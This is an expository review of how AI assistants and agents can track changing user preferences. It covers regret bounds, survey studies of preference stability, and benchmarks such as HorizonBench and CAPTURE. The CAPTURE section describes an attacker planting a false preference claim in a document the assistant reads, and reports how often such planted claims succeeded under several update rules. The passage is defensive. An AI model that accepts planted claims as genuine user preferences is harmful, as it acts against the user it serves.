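In the proof, an opponent divides the rounds into blocks and, in each block, makes one randomly drawn option better than the rest by a small margin ε. The learner needs roughly 1/ε² tries to detect this margin, so the opponent makes each block about that long. By the time the learner could know which option is best, a new block has begun and the best option has been redrawn. A smaller margin reduces the loss from each mistake but takes longer to detect, and the exponents in the formula come from the margin that best balances these two effects for the opponent.

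The learner must balance remembering against forgetting, like the designer who had to decide how much extra weight to give Helen's recent orders. Besbes and colleagues showed that a policy that restarts at regular intervals, discarding everything it has learned, comes within a small factor of the lower bound.

Dividing the bound by T gives an average loss per decision of at least C × (K × change per round)^(1/3). If a person's tastes keep changing at a steady rate, this bound doesn't shrink, however many years the agent works for them. If nothing changes, the average loss falls towards zero. Because of the cube root, tastes must change one-eighth as fast for the bound to halve.

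Related problems have similar limits. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, found the same dependence on K, V_T and T when the learner sees only which of two options a person prefers, which is closer to what an agent can learn from an order. A cube root also appears in older work on prediction. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) recounts that if the source of the data drifts by at most Δ per step, the expected error for yes-or-no predictions is of order (νΔ)^(1/3), where ν measures the richness of the set of rules the learner considers, and that no method can improve on this rate.

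Min and Russo's bound has a different form because they count only changes in which option is best. In the hardest cases with K options, every algorithm loses at least C·σ·√(K/τ) per period, where C is a constant, σ measures the noise and τ is the average time between such changes. In their example, the values of two options swing wildly over 1,000 periods, but mostly together, so the better option changes only five times. In their tests, these shared swings barely affected the algorithms' performance. If Helen enjoys all food less in a heatwave, her agent can ignore that change.

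Removing the noise would not be enough either. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) considers a learner that observes the exact value of whatever it picks. Another option can still become the best one while the value of the learner's pick stays the same. Helen may accurately report every week that she likes beef as much as ever, while a friend's dal has made her like lentils more. The agent can find this out only by trying lentils or asking about them, which is usually a waste.

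A similar problem arises in training language models on people's judgments. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that the usual methods treat a change of preference as noise, as the logit rule did with Helen's lentils. Their method discounts older judgments. They tested it on the model Llama 2, using artificial data with 100 time steps and a switch in preferences partway through. When the switch came late and affected most of the examples, the usual methods learned the old preferences, and the difference in accuracy was as much as 20%. Discounting works because some of the judgments were made after the switch. If the switch had come after the last example, no way of weighting the old judgments could have revealed it.

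### Two customers with the same history

Imagine that Helen's neighbour Ruth has the same record as Helen, with the same orders on the same days and the same typed messages. On Tuesday Helen gives up beef and Ruth doesn't, and neither tells anyone. On Thursday each woman's agent has to fill a basket.

Helen's and Ruth's records are identical, so any algorithm that decides from the record must order beef for both with the same probability, b (0 or 1 if it doesn't use chance). It is then wrong about Helen with probability b and about Ruth with probability 1 − b. These add up to one, so it is wrong at least half the time for at least one of them. More computing power doesn't help, and neither does a longer history if it is the same for both.

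The same history can fit several sequences of preferences, so when Li and colleagues wanted to test AI assistants, real conversations had no known correct answers to score them against. They instead decided what each simulated user wanted and when that changed, then generated the conversations from those decisions.

Armstrong and Mindermann's bound on regret depends on a similar pair, but no amount of observation could tell those two apart. Helen's next free choice, or one sentence from her, might distinguish her from Ruth. Helen's case is therefore a hard limit in the first sense, that evidence is missing.

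Fresh evidence sometimes doesn't help. Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, construct a case with three options. In each round, the person's ranking is randomly either 1, 2, 3 or the reverse. Option 2 is always nearly as good as the best, so an agent that always picked it would do well. But whichever two options the agent compares, each wins half the time, so it can't learn which option is the safe one. Every algorithm loses at least T/8 over T rounds in the worst case of this kind.

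Anyone would find it hard to shop for a person whose ranking reversed at random every day, but Suk and Agarwal also show which conditions remove the difficulty. In their example, option 1, when ranked first, always beats option 3, although it barely beats option 2 and option 2 barely beats option 3. If the options instead have a consistent order at each moment, and the first option's lead over the third is no greater than its lead over the second plus the second's lead over the third, an algorithm can follow the important shifts without knowing in advance how many there will be.

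### How much the limit costs

The argument about Helen and Ruth shows that no agent can be right about everyone, but an agent could still be right about nearly everyone. If 5 in 100 customers with this record have changed, an agent that orders beef for all of them is right 95% of the time. The lower bounds for bandits describe the worst case, in which an opponent arranges the changes to do as much harm as possible. They show how the loss grows, but they don't give the loss on Helen's groceries in dollars.

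All these limits also depend on what the agent observes. The inequality for H does not apply to an agent that has H and something more, such as a remark in conversation. The extra information needed may be very small. Min and Russo imagine an informant who can see the hidden state and sends messages to the decision-maker. To keep the decision-maker's choices right, the messages must carry information at least as fast as changes in the best option generate it. For Helen's 5% monthly chance of a flip, that is about 0.29 bits a month, and a monthly yes-or-no answer can carry up to one bit.

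The limit is mild when change is slow. If p is 1% a month instead of 5%, the agent is still right 89% of the time after a year without a choice, and under the rule for a single order it doesn't need to ask a question until month 26. If the agent also knows how much tastes can change in total, it can permanently rule out some options. Zhang shows that, with exact observations, any option that starts behind the best by more than twice the total possible change can never catch up.

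Predictable change does little harm even when it is frequent. Min and Russo give the example of a system that follows a known daily pattern, so that the best action changes almost every hour. Only the random departures from the pattern make the system hard to manage. Similarly, if Helen gives up meat every Lent, an agent that knows this can predict the change from the date.

Mistakes also matter less when they are easy to correct, partly because people complain about them. Suppose Helen would complain about four out of five unwanted packs of mince. A month after her last choice, the chance that she has gone off beef is 5%. If the agent delivers beef and hears nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. As long as she stays silent after each monthly delivery, the chance of error at the next one levels off at about 6%, compared with 36% after a year in which the agent learns nothing, and a $2 question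 is no longer worth asking. *Sampling for Data Freshness Optimization* (2018) notes more generally that when the timing of observations depends on the state, the age of the last one no longer determines how much the agent knows. But learning from silence only works if the agent is right about Helen's habit of complaining. If she quietly gives the mince to Ruth instead, the agent will become more confident without becoming more accurate.

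Sometimes the agent can avoid the gamble. If ordering lentils would lose Helen only $1 of value if she still eats beef, and ordering beef would lose her $10 if she has become vegetarian, lentils become the better order once the chance of a change passes 9%, which happens in the second month. From then on, the expected loss from ordering lentils is below $1, so again no question is worth its $2 cost. Min and Russo similarly suggest that, when conditions change too fast to follow, it is better to aim for a steadier series of choices that is good enough than for the best one.

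Every figure for Helen depends on p, and her agent doesn't know p. Zhang proved that this ignorance worsens results even when observations are exact. A single policy meant for every possible amount of change must sometimes do worse than a policy given the right amount, by a factor that grows at least as fast as (T/K)^(1/4). If Helen's agent assumes too little change, it will go on ordering mince, and if it assumes too much, it will keep asking her about a taste she has had since childhood.

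## How often people's preferences change

Estimating p requires asking the same people the same questions more than once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues point out in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) that researchers who survey people's moral views to build them into AI systems almost always ask only once.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

Boerstler and colleagues showed people pairs of imaginary patients who both needed a kidney, and asked which of the two should get the only one available. Participants completed up to ten sessions in two weeks, and the same six pairs appeared among the 60 in every session. The researchers analyzed answers from 52 people in the larger of their two studies. On three pairs designed to be easy, at most 1% of answers differed from the person's usual answer. On three hard pairs, 12 to 14% differed. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answers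 throughout.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study with more people. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions. Sessions were about two days apart, so all five took a little over a week. Each patient was described by eight features, including years on the waiting list, years of life to be gained, number of children and past violent crimes. Each session again had 60 pairs, and six of these came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of patients and features each time so that nobody would recognise a pair. In two of the six repeated pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. The other four pairs were more evenly balanced.

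On average, between 6% and 20% of a person's answers differed from their usual one, depending on the pair, with the fewest differing on the two lopsided pairs. If each answer has a 20% chance of differing from the usual one, two answers to the same question will conflict 32% of the time. Someone who tossed a coin each of the six times a pair was shown would differ from their usual answer about 34% of the time rather than 50%, because whichever patient they chose more often would count as their usual choice. A rate of 20% is therefore more than half the rate expected from random choice.

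Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then checked how often the models from two sessions predicted that the person would give the kidney to the same patient. Agreement fell only slightly as the sessions got further apart (rank correlation −0.12).

Some disagreement between such models comes from fitting them to too little data. In the earlier study, Boerstler and colleagues simulated a chooser who followed one fixed set of rules perfectly, and fitted a separate model to its answers from each session. These models agreed only 88.6% of the time on average, because 60 answers aren't enough to pin down even a perfectly consistent rule. Models of the same real person in different sessions agreed 79.6% of the time, so more than half of their disagreement could come from the lack of data.

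### A change of mind or noise

In the earlier example, Helen made 80 of her chillies with beef and 20 with lentils. That would count as 20% instability in these studies, although the logit rule explains it without any change in her utilities.

Time can help to separate change from noise. Random slips make two answers conflict equally often whether they are an hour or a year apart, whereas lasting changes accumulate. Suppose each answer has a chance e of departing from what the person prefers at that moment, and the preference itself flips with probability p each month. Then two answers given n months apart conflict with probability

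(1 − (1 − 2e)²(1 − 2p)^n) / 2.

Suppose a person is asked the same two-option question twice. If each answer has a 10% chance of misreporting their preference, and the preference has a 5% chance of switching each month, the two answers will differ 18% of the time when given on the same day, 19% after eight days, 33% after six months and 41% after a year. The same-day 18% is all noise, and the increase after that comes from changes in preference. An eight-day study would therefore record mostly noise and miss nearly all of the change that occurs over a year.

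Comparing answers given minutes apart would measure the noise directly. Keswani and colleagues showed each repeated pair twice per session, but their stability score pools those answers with answers from different days. They looked instead at what goes with instability, and found that people gave less stable answers when a pair was close by their own standards, when they weighed more features, and, to a modest extent, when they took longer to answer. They conclude that the instability isn't just random noise. The result for close pairs only weakly supports this, because the logit rule also predicts less stable answers to close pairs from someone whose preferences are fixed.

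There is better evidence that people weren't being careless. On the hard pairs, Boerstler and colleagues found that people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For one pair, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. Participants also had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. Most of the departures were probably deliberate, even if the person would have decided differently the next day.

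Keswani and colleagues then divided participants into four groups, according to whether their answers were stable and whether the models fitted to those answers were stable. People with stable answers came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case an agent should probably ignore the change, or they may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case it should adapt to the change. Another 55 people gave unstable answers while their models stayed much the same, which looks like random variation in answers from people with a settled way of deciding. The largest group, with 153 people, was unstable on both measures. These people kept changing how much weight they gave to each feature, and they answered faster than the group of 55. They could have been reconsidering, or answering haphazardly.

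Choices alone don't reveal which it was, and Keswani and colleagues call this an apparently fundamental limitation of learning preferences from choices. They want future studies to collect people's reasons as well. (Even a genuine change of mind leaves open whether the earlier or the later preference should count.)

People with unstable preferences were harder to predict. Models trained separately on each person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The difference was 5 points for a version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, trained on everyone's answers together, but that model did worse than the individual ones for every group.

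Random answers are as hard to predict as changed preferences, so these gaps can't be used to tell the two apart. In a more useful test, a model was trained on one session and used to predict answers in later ones. In three cases out of four, its error for the group that was unstable on both measures rose significantly with the number of questions since training. The rise was small, at most about 1.6 percentage points each time that number doubled. Changing preferences would produce this pattern, but so would tiredness if it made people answer more erratically in later sessions.

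### Before and after an event

The survey that Li and colleagues published with HorizonBench is closer to what a household agent deals with than choices between imaginary patients are, and it lasted longer. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys and gave 83,024 ratings on seven-point scales. Each time, they rated the same 52 everyday preferences, such as those about spicy food, crowds and financial risk. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, and named and rated six preferences it might affect. Two weeks later, they reported whether it had happened and rated the six again.

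Li and colleagues counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By that standard, 17.5% of 470 events changed preferences (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%), though the result depends heavily on the cut-off. They used this estimate to decide how often simulated users' preferences should change in their test of AI models.

| Smallest move that counts | Events after which two to five ratings moved that far |
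|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

People's ratings of the same thing vary even when nothing has happened to them in between. Li and colleagues could have used events that participants had cancelled as a comparison, but they left cancelled and delayed events out of this analysis, so we can't tell how much of the 17.5% is noise.

By a rough calculation, that baseline could be about 17.5%. That share of events would qualify, even if none had any effect, if each of the six ratings independently had a 13% chance of moving three points by accident. Allowing for rounding, a random error with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points in each rating would be enough to produce that 13% chance.

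Independent errors don't fit the data perfectly, though. They would change an average of 2.2 ratings per qualifying event, and the actual average was 2.6. Ratings would tend to change together if the events mattered, but also if some participants rated erratically or were in a bad mood on the day of the survey. The true share of events that changed preferences could be well below 17.5%, and the published figures aren't enough to determine how far below.

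The survey is a poor guide to how often anyone's liking for beef changes in an ordinary month, because participants picked preferences that something new might affect. Taken at face value, it implies faster change than the 5% a month assumed for Helen. Over two weeks, ratings that moved three points or more in the qualifying events alone made up 7.6% of all the event-linked ratings. But a move of three points can also be a drop from strong liking to indifference, which is less than a reversal. The sample was also unusual, since nearly everyone was under 40, four in five were single, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

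### Risk and patience over the years

Attitudes to risk have the longest records. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 long-running panels that had measured the risk preferences of 579,114 people in 358 ways. Much like the formula above, its method separates random error from change. Random error keeps the correlation between two measurements below 1 even when the interval is short, and the correlation falls further as the interval grows and people change.

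The correlation between two measurements taken a short time apart gives a measure's reliability, meaning the share of the variation between people that isn't random error. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites a correlation of 0.8, usually over one or two weeks, as a sign of good reliability. Few measures of risk preference come close to 0.8.

| How researchers measured risk preference | Average reliability |
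|---|---|
| Asking people how willing they are to take risks | 0.61 |
| Asking how often they do risky things, such as drinking | 0.60 |
| Having them choose between gambles, or similar tasks | 0.25 |

If the HorizonBench survey's ratings had a reliability of only 0.61 and a standard deviation of 1.9 points, the random error in each rating would be about 1.2 points, which could produce the whole 17.5%.

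The low figure for gambles weakens the case for trusting people's choices over what they say. Ellis and Huang found that earlier choices predicted new ones better than written prompts did, but their subjects made the new choices within the same half-hour and in the same kind of task. Over longer periods, what people say about their attitude to risk is more stable than their choices. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that this is because people answering a general question draw on many remembered episodes, while a laboratory task captures only one and also depends on skill with numbers.

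An agent can estimate a preference more reliably by averaging over many choices. If ten tasks each had a reliability of 0.25 and their errors were independent, their average would have a reliability of 0.77. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, combined 39 measures and found evidence of a general and stable tendency to take risks. Helen's agent can similarly average over her hundred orders, but an average over two years also mixes her present taste with what she liked at the start.

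Inferring a person's preferences in one part of life from those in another is risky. The average correlation between two measures of risk preference was only 0.17 in Bagaïni and colleagues' data, and unreliable measures explained little of why it was so low. Someone's cautious investments therefore give an agent very little evidence about whether she would enjoy a skiing holiday. Specific habits can be much steadier. For example, reports of how much people smoke had a reliability of 0.91.

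Self-reported willingness to take risks was most stable in middle age, so an agent should expect more change in a student than in the student's parents. This is another reason not to apply the HorizonBench rate to everyone.

Preferences that look steady over years can still change from day to day. *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (2022) reports daily measurements from 2,266 people during 2020. Their patience and risk aversion moved with the daily change in the number of people in hospital with COVID-19, although comparisons of averages across longer periods suggested that both were stable. A cautious choice on a day of frightening news may be weak evidence of what the same person will choose next month.

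Some economists would deny that the news changed anybody's preferences. *Does the COVID-19 pandemic lockdown affect risk attitudes?* describes George Stigler and Gary Becker's argument that economists should treat tastes as fixed and explain differences in behaviour by prices, incomes and other circumstances. Whether tastes or circumstances changed matters to an agent that can observe the circumstances, because it can use them to predict the change in behaviour. If the agent can't observe them, a person's earlier choice is just as misleading in either case.

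### What people expect of themselves

If people could foresee their own changes, an agent could ask Helen in January what she will want in June. At every survey, Li and colleagues asked participants to forecast their own ratings up to twelve weeks ahead. They released the forecasts but did not report their accuracy. Citing 2003 work by the economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, they expect participants to show "projection bias", the tendency to overestimate how closely our future tastes will resemble our present ones. If they did, their forecasts should change less over time than the ratings they later gave.

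The psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson described a related pattern in 2013 and called it the "end of history illusion". In surveys of more than 19,000 people, adults generally reported that they had changed a good deal over the past ten years but expected to change much less over the next ten. Part of this gap may arise because people misremember what they used to like and exaggerate how much they have changed.

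It may be sensible for a person to predict that her preferences will stay the same. If her tastes drift at random, she can't make a better forecast, even though she knows from experience that they will change. The forecast will nearly always be wrong, but it won't be biased. She would be under an illusion if she felt sure of it or overlooked a change that was predictable. For example, people tend to gain self-control and think further ahead as they get older, according to the studies reviewed in *Constructive Alignment* (2026). An agent that asks a person what she will want in the future should therefore also ask how sure she is.

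### Where old choices still serve

Old choices are most useful where one option was clearly better for the person. On the easy kidney pairs, people almost never departed from their usual answer, though only over two weeks. Some evidence on shopping covers a longer period. *Modeling and Forecasting the Evolution of Preferences over Time* (2017) cites a 2012 study by Bronnenberg and colleagues, who found that brand preferences fade slowly once formed. An agent can probably keep buying the same brand of tinned tomatoes for years without asking.

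In close calls, though, even yesterday's choice may not predict today's. A wrong guess matters little if Helen is nearly indifferent between two soups, but if she is choosing who should get a kidney, an answer she might reverse tomorrow decides whether somebody gets one. Neither kidney study lasted long enough to show whether such judgments hold for years. Choosing can also change the preference itself. *Constructive Alignment* notes that this happens most often when the preference was weak or uncertain to begin with, so a first purchase in an unfamiliar category is a poor basis for a standing order.

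Past choices are least reliable after a new experience that bears directly on them. The HorizonBench survey doesn't provide a reliable rate for such changes, but an agent that knows its user has just had a baby or moved abroad has good reason to ask again about meals and bedtimes, and little reason to ask about tomatoes. Helen's agent would have had no such warning, because nothing else happened on the Tuesday she made up her mind.

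## How well AI agents notice that a preference has changed

People who change their minds often leave more clues than Helen did. When someone mentions a new baby, a friend would expect their meals and bedtimes to change, even if they said nothing about either. Li and colleagues built HorizonBench to measure whether AI models make such inferences.

### Six months of conversation, then a question

HorizonBench has 360 simulated users. For each one, a language model wrote six months of conversation with an AI assistant, about 4,300 messages, or roughly the length of a 400-page book. Each user reveals preferences while talking, many of them about how the assistant should respond. Later, a life event changes some of these preferences, and the user mentions the event without stating the new preferences.

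One simulated user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, just after a breakup, she likes the assistant to comfort her with stories and images. By November, after a fire at the restaurant and a national heritage award, among other events, she prefers step-by-step plans. In December, on the eve of a radio debate, she asks the assistant to boost her confidence, and the model under test has to pick one of five replies. One describes a lone advocate walking to City Hall at dawn, the kind of reply she would have liked in September. The correct one gives her three steps for the debate. The others offer questions to reflect on, quick tips and sympathy.

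All five replies suit the moment, so a model can find the right one only by using what it has learned about the user. The September reply helps distinguish a failure to recall Mei Ling's tastes from a failure to update them. A model that can't recall them should spread its errors over all four wrong replies, while one that recalls what she said but never updates it should pick the September reply.

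### What 25 models scored

The test has 4,245 questions, and 59% of them are about a preference that has changed. Here are the scores of four of the 25 models, with the average for all 25.

| Model | All questions | Preference unchanged | Preference changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (the best) | 52.8% | 54.8% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.2% | 45.3% | 38.4% |
| GPT-4o | 24.6% | 25.7% | 23.9% |
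| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 15.4% | 12.2% |
| Average of 25 models | 26.3% | 27.9% | 25.1% |

Every model did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. When they answered wrongly, all of them picked the outdated reply more often than the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly.

Both effects are small, though. The average gap between changed and unchanged preferences is 2.7 points, so most of the errors have little to do with change. The outdated reply made up 29.2% of wrong answers on average, and much of the excess comes from conversations written by OpenAI's o3, one of the three models used to write them. The figure was 38.2% on those conversations, but 24.6% on the ones written by Gemini 3 Flash, which supplied more than half of the questions.

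Random guessing would score 20%, and ten models scored lower because of how Li and colleagues selected the questions. They first gave each candidate question to five models without the full history and kept it only if all five got it wrong, which left 9.4% of about 45,000 candidates. This removed questions that a model could answer with ordinary good sense. In the remaining questions, the reply that looks most sensible to a stranger is usually wrong for the user, so a model that ignores the history will do worse than one that guesses at random.

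When the selection required only three of the five models to answer a question wrongly, the average score rose by 11.9 points and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 73.7%. The scores therefore don't measure how often an assistant would get a preference wrong in ordinary use. Under this looser selection, the old preference still accounted for 54.3% of wrong answers, about twice the share expected if errors were spread evenly across the wrong options.

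### Missing information or a failure to infer

A model might miss a change because the conversations contain too little evidence of it, or because it fails to use the evidence they do contain. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues took 200 questions about changed preferences and cut each history down to the conversations that expressed the old preference, the conversation about the life event, and any later conversations that expressed the new preference. In a second version, they added one sentence in which the user states the change outright. They gave both versions to two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

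| Evidence of the change | GPT-6 Astra, as written | With the change stated | Gemini 4 Argon, as written | With the change stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 questions | 27.0% | 49.0% | 58.0% | 69.0% |
| Life event only (109 questions) | 20.2% | 46.8% | 51.4% | 63.3% |
| Life event and later remarks (91 questions) | 35.2% | 51.6% | 65.9% | 75.8% |

Given the full six months of history, the two models scored 28.5% and 63.5% on the same questions. Cutting the text to about a twentieth of its length didn't improve either score, so the length of the history isn't the main obstacle.

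Gemini 4 Argon's 63.5% is also well above the 51.3% that Claude Opus 4.5 scored on changed preferences. The comparison is rough because the two models answered different sets of questions, but it is a good reason not to treat 52.8% as the highest score a model can reach. GPT-6 Astra's result shows that a newer model isn't always better at noticing changed preferences.

The bottom row of the table covers questions where the user had already expressed the new preference in a conversation that the model read. GPT-6 Astra got almost two thirds of these questions wrong, even though it had the information it needed.

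Most of the preference changes in the middle row could be inferred, even though the model had only the life event to go on. Li and colleagues had three people answer each of 60 questions, showing them the old preference and what the user had said about the event. On the 36 questions where the event was the only evidence, the majority picked the intended new preference 83% of the time. The people had an easier task than the models, because they knew which preference to think about and chose between short descriptions instead of full replies. On 42 questions that all three people got right, GPT-6 Astra scored only 33.3% with the full history, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.2%.

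Real life events probably reveal less about preference changes than these do, because a language model wrote each of these events together with the changes it was supposed to cause, which makes them fit unusually well. In the survey of real people, at most about one event in six changed preferences by the main measure, so an assistant that revised its estimate of someone's preferences after every life event would often be wrong.

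GPT-6 Astra also got about half of the questions wrong when the user had stated the new preference outright. Neither missing information nor a failure to infer can explain those errors. Some of the replies may not reflect the intended preference clearly, since both models could name the preference behind a single reply only about 82% of the time. But much of the problem seems to be that the model fails to use a preference it has just read.

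As a control, Li and colleagues replaced the added sentence with one about clearing out an email inbox. The email sentence made no difference to GPT-6 Astra's score but raised Gemini 4 Argon's by 4.6 points, so perhaps only about half of Gemini 4 Argon's 11-point gain came from learning about the change.

These two models had the relevant evidence, which Helen's agent never did, so many of their errors were not due to any hard limit.

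### Search, memory and notes

Assistants that serve someone for years can't reread the whole record each time, so many search it for relevant passages. Li and colleagues tried four ways of replacing the full history with ten selected messages, including keyword search and taking the most recent ones. All four lowered the scores of all five models tested. Claude Opus 4.5 lost about ten points with keyword search.

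Keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of the questions, fewer than the 22.1% that picking messages at random would have found. For example, Mei Ling's request for confidence before a debate shares no words with a chat about a heritage award, so a search for similar text misses the one conversation that explains what she wants.

Keeping notes during the conversations didn't solve the problem either. GPT-4.1 scored 19.9% with Mem0, a tool that stores memories as the conversations happen, and 19.3% with the full history. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon also took notes on the shortened histories, and were told to record any preference that had changed and why. When they answered from their notes alone, they scored 21.5% and 42.0%, which is 5.5 and 16 points lower than when they read the conversations.

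*EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly examined what a memory system had kept. Its PersonaMem-Evo test has 505 four-option questions about ten simulated users whose preferences change in several steps. For example, one user likes strenuous hikes, avoids hiking after an injury, and then enjoys gentle walks after recovering. Eight models using a memory system called A-Mem answered 47.3% of the questions correctly on average, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

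A closer analysis looked at questions about how a preference had developed. The memory held all the necessary evidence for 92% of the questions, but only 47% of the answers were right. Part of this gap may arise because the system failed to retrieve evidence it had stored. But PersonaMem-Evo and HorizonBench both found that an assistant can have a complete record of a change and still give the wrong answer.

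Xu and colleagues got a small improvement, 1.7 points on the average score, by keeping a history of every revision to the memory, with the old version, the new one and the reason for the change. In the closer analysis, the gain was about five points on questions about how a preference had developed. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes a system that similarly keeps a withdrawn preference and marks it as withdrawn. If the system deleted the preference, it couldn't recognise a suggestion that brought the same thing back in different words. Helen's agent, for example, should keep a record that she used to eat beef, so that it can recognise meatballs as something she has given up.

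Checking a draft reply before sending it may help an agent more than having a better memory. In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) had a system draft a reply, look for outdated assumptions in the draft and then repair it. This improved accuracy on HorizonBench, and most of the gain came from examining the draft. But the system used a well-organised memory derived from the test's correct records, which no real assistant would have.

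### Choosing a reply and writing one

An agent that fills a shopping basket has to work out what belongs in it, without being given five possible baskets that include the right one. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much difference such options make. In one of their examples, a user tells the assistant that she likes savoury food, then starts trying out local bakeries, and later says that she now enjoys sweet things.

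After a revision of this kind, eight models picked a suitable reply from four options 83.5% of the time. When they wrote their own replies, only 47.9% took a suitable approach, and 52% mainly acted on an existing preference when they should have adjusted or checked first. The real difference between choosing and writing is smaller than it looks, because two of the four options were always suitable and guessing would have scored 50%. When told the right approach, the models could follow it 95% of the time.

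Overlooking a known preference can be dangerous. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that learns of a user's peanut allergy while polishing an email and stores it correctly, then overlooks it when recommending a Thai dish. The allergy hasn't changed, so the example is consistent with the low scores on unchanged preferences in HorizonBench. An agent's ability to repeat a preference when asked is weak evidence that it will follow that preference when it buys things for the user.

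### Whether the change is real

An agent that believed every new remark would avoid acting on outdated preferences, but it would mistake passing feelings for lasting changes. If Helen says "no more beef, ever" after a large Sunday roast, she may want beef again by Thursday.

*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tests for both kinds of error using 2,400 simulated histories that cover health, politics, personal values and products. In some sessions, the user revises a view because of new evidence. In others, the conversation invites a change but contains no new evidence. After each session, the model estimates the user's views on a scale from −1 to 1.

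Giving models five relevant earlier sessions improved their tracking of real revisions by 0.09 on average, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This doesn't conflict with HorizonBench, because the comparison here is with models that saw only the current session. Searching the history can work better than having none, even if it works less well than reading all of it.

The same help barely changed the models' scores for resisting unfounded changes, and the models that were best at tracking revisions were not the best at resisting unfounded ones. GPT-4o, for example, scored 0.83 for tracking and 0.61 for resistance, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 and 0.81. Myakala and colleagues conclude that the two abilities trade off against each other.

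Their formula for resistance makes this doubtful. It compares the direction the model's estimate moved with the direction the user's actual view moved, and the more closely they match, the lower the score. A model that correctly followed a small, unexplained change of mind would therefore lose points. If the user's view didn't move at all, the score would be perfect whatever the model did.

A simpler measure is how often the estimate changed when there was new evidence minus how often it changed when there was none. All seven models scored above zero, and the earlier sessions improved all seven scores. The models were from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do. New evidence is also a better test of whether someone's view about vaccines has changed than of whether their taste has, because Helen can stop liking beef without a reason.

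*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes an assistant that knows its user likes detailed technical explanations. The assistant then reads a sentence saying that the user wants short summaries without code. The user may have moved into management, may want brevity only in morning meetings, or may be joking after a long answer. A stranger may also have hidden the sentence in a document that the assistant opened.

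If the assistant looks only at how recent a claim is and where it came from, it can't avoid mistakes. Hossain and colleagues proved that, against the worst stranger the assistant could face,

share of planted claims accepted + share of genuine changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ measures how different the two kinds of claim can look by those two clues. It is 0 if they look identical and 1 if they never look alike. Helen and her neighbour Ruth, whose records were identical, are like the case where δ is 0. An assistant can do better by also using the rest of the history, such as whether the user has wavered on this point before.

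The CAPTURE system can revise a preference, limit it to one setting, hold a claim back until something confirms it, or ask the user. The table compares CAPTURE with simpler rules on 480 simulated histories.

| Rule for updating | Genuine changes followed | Jokes, slips and weak hints accepted | Planted claims that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the most recent statements | 85.7% | 41.2% | 51.6% |
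| Replace whatever a new statement contradicts | 81.5% | 24.1% | 34.8% |
| Trust only what comes from the user directly | 74.1% | 19.6% | 20.0% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 8.9% | 11.5% |

Much of the advantage comes from training on labelled examples of each case, since a simpler model trained on the same labels did nearly as well. CAPTURE differed most from the other rules when a user wanted different things in different settings. It limited the new preference to its setting in 71% of such cases, while the rule that replaces contradicted preferences did so in 4%. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) reports a similar weakness in assistants that keep their memory in files. The files helped them keep up with changes over time, but the assistants also applied preferences from one context in another.

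Hossain and colleagues also ran CAPTURE on HorizonBench. It resolved contradictions better than the simpler rules did, but it revised preferences no better than a rule that favours recent statements. They used their own measures, so these results can't be compared with the 52.8%.

The researchers then tested the systems on conversations with forty real users, who talked to an assistant in four to six sessions over two to three weeks. After each session, the users labelled every preference that a program had extracted from their words as genuine, temporary, specific to a context, or incorrect. The researchers planted some claims in these conversations and replayed them to each system. Replies based on CAPTURE's memory beat replies without any personalisation in 67.5% of comparisons, against 63.0% for the rule that replaces contradicted preferences, though the margins of error overlap. The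 participants themselves rated the replies 4.1 and 3.8 out of 5, respectively.

The replay made CAPTURE's task easier by answering each of the system's questions with the participant's stored label, so the system never got a vague or mistaken reply. The participants also labelled only what the program had extracted. If one of them had given up beef without mentioning it, no system would have been penalized for missing the change.

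## Evidence besides choices: questions, conversation and measurement

Helen's agent could not distinguish her from her neighbour Ruth because it had only their identical records, but one question on Wednesday would have told them apart. The strongest reply to the claim of a hard limit is that an agent can ask a person questions instead of waiting for her to choose. It can also time her decisions, read what she has written over the years and, at least in a laboratory, measure how her brain responds to a picture of mince.

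### How long a choice takes

People usually decide quickly when they like one option much more than the other, and slowly when they like both about equally. Psychologists find the same pattern in tasks with a right answer, even when people only have to say which of two numbers is larger. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, used this pattern to infer preferences without the logit rule's assumptions about random noise.

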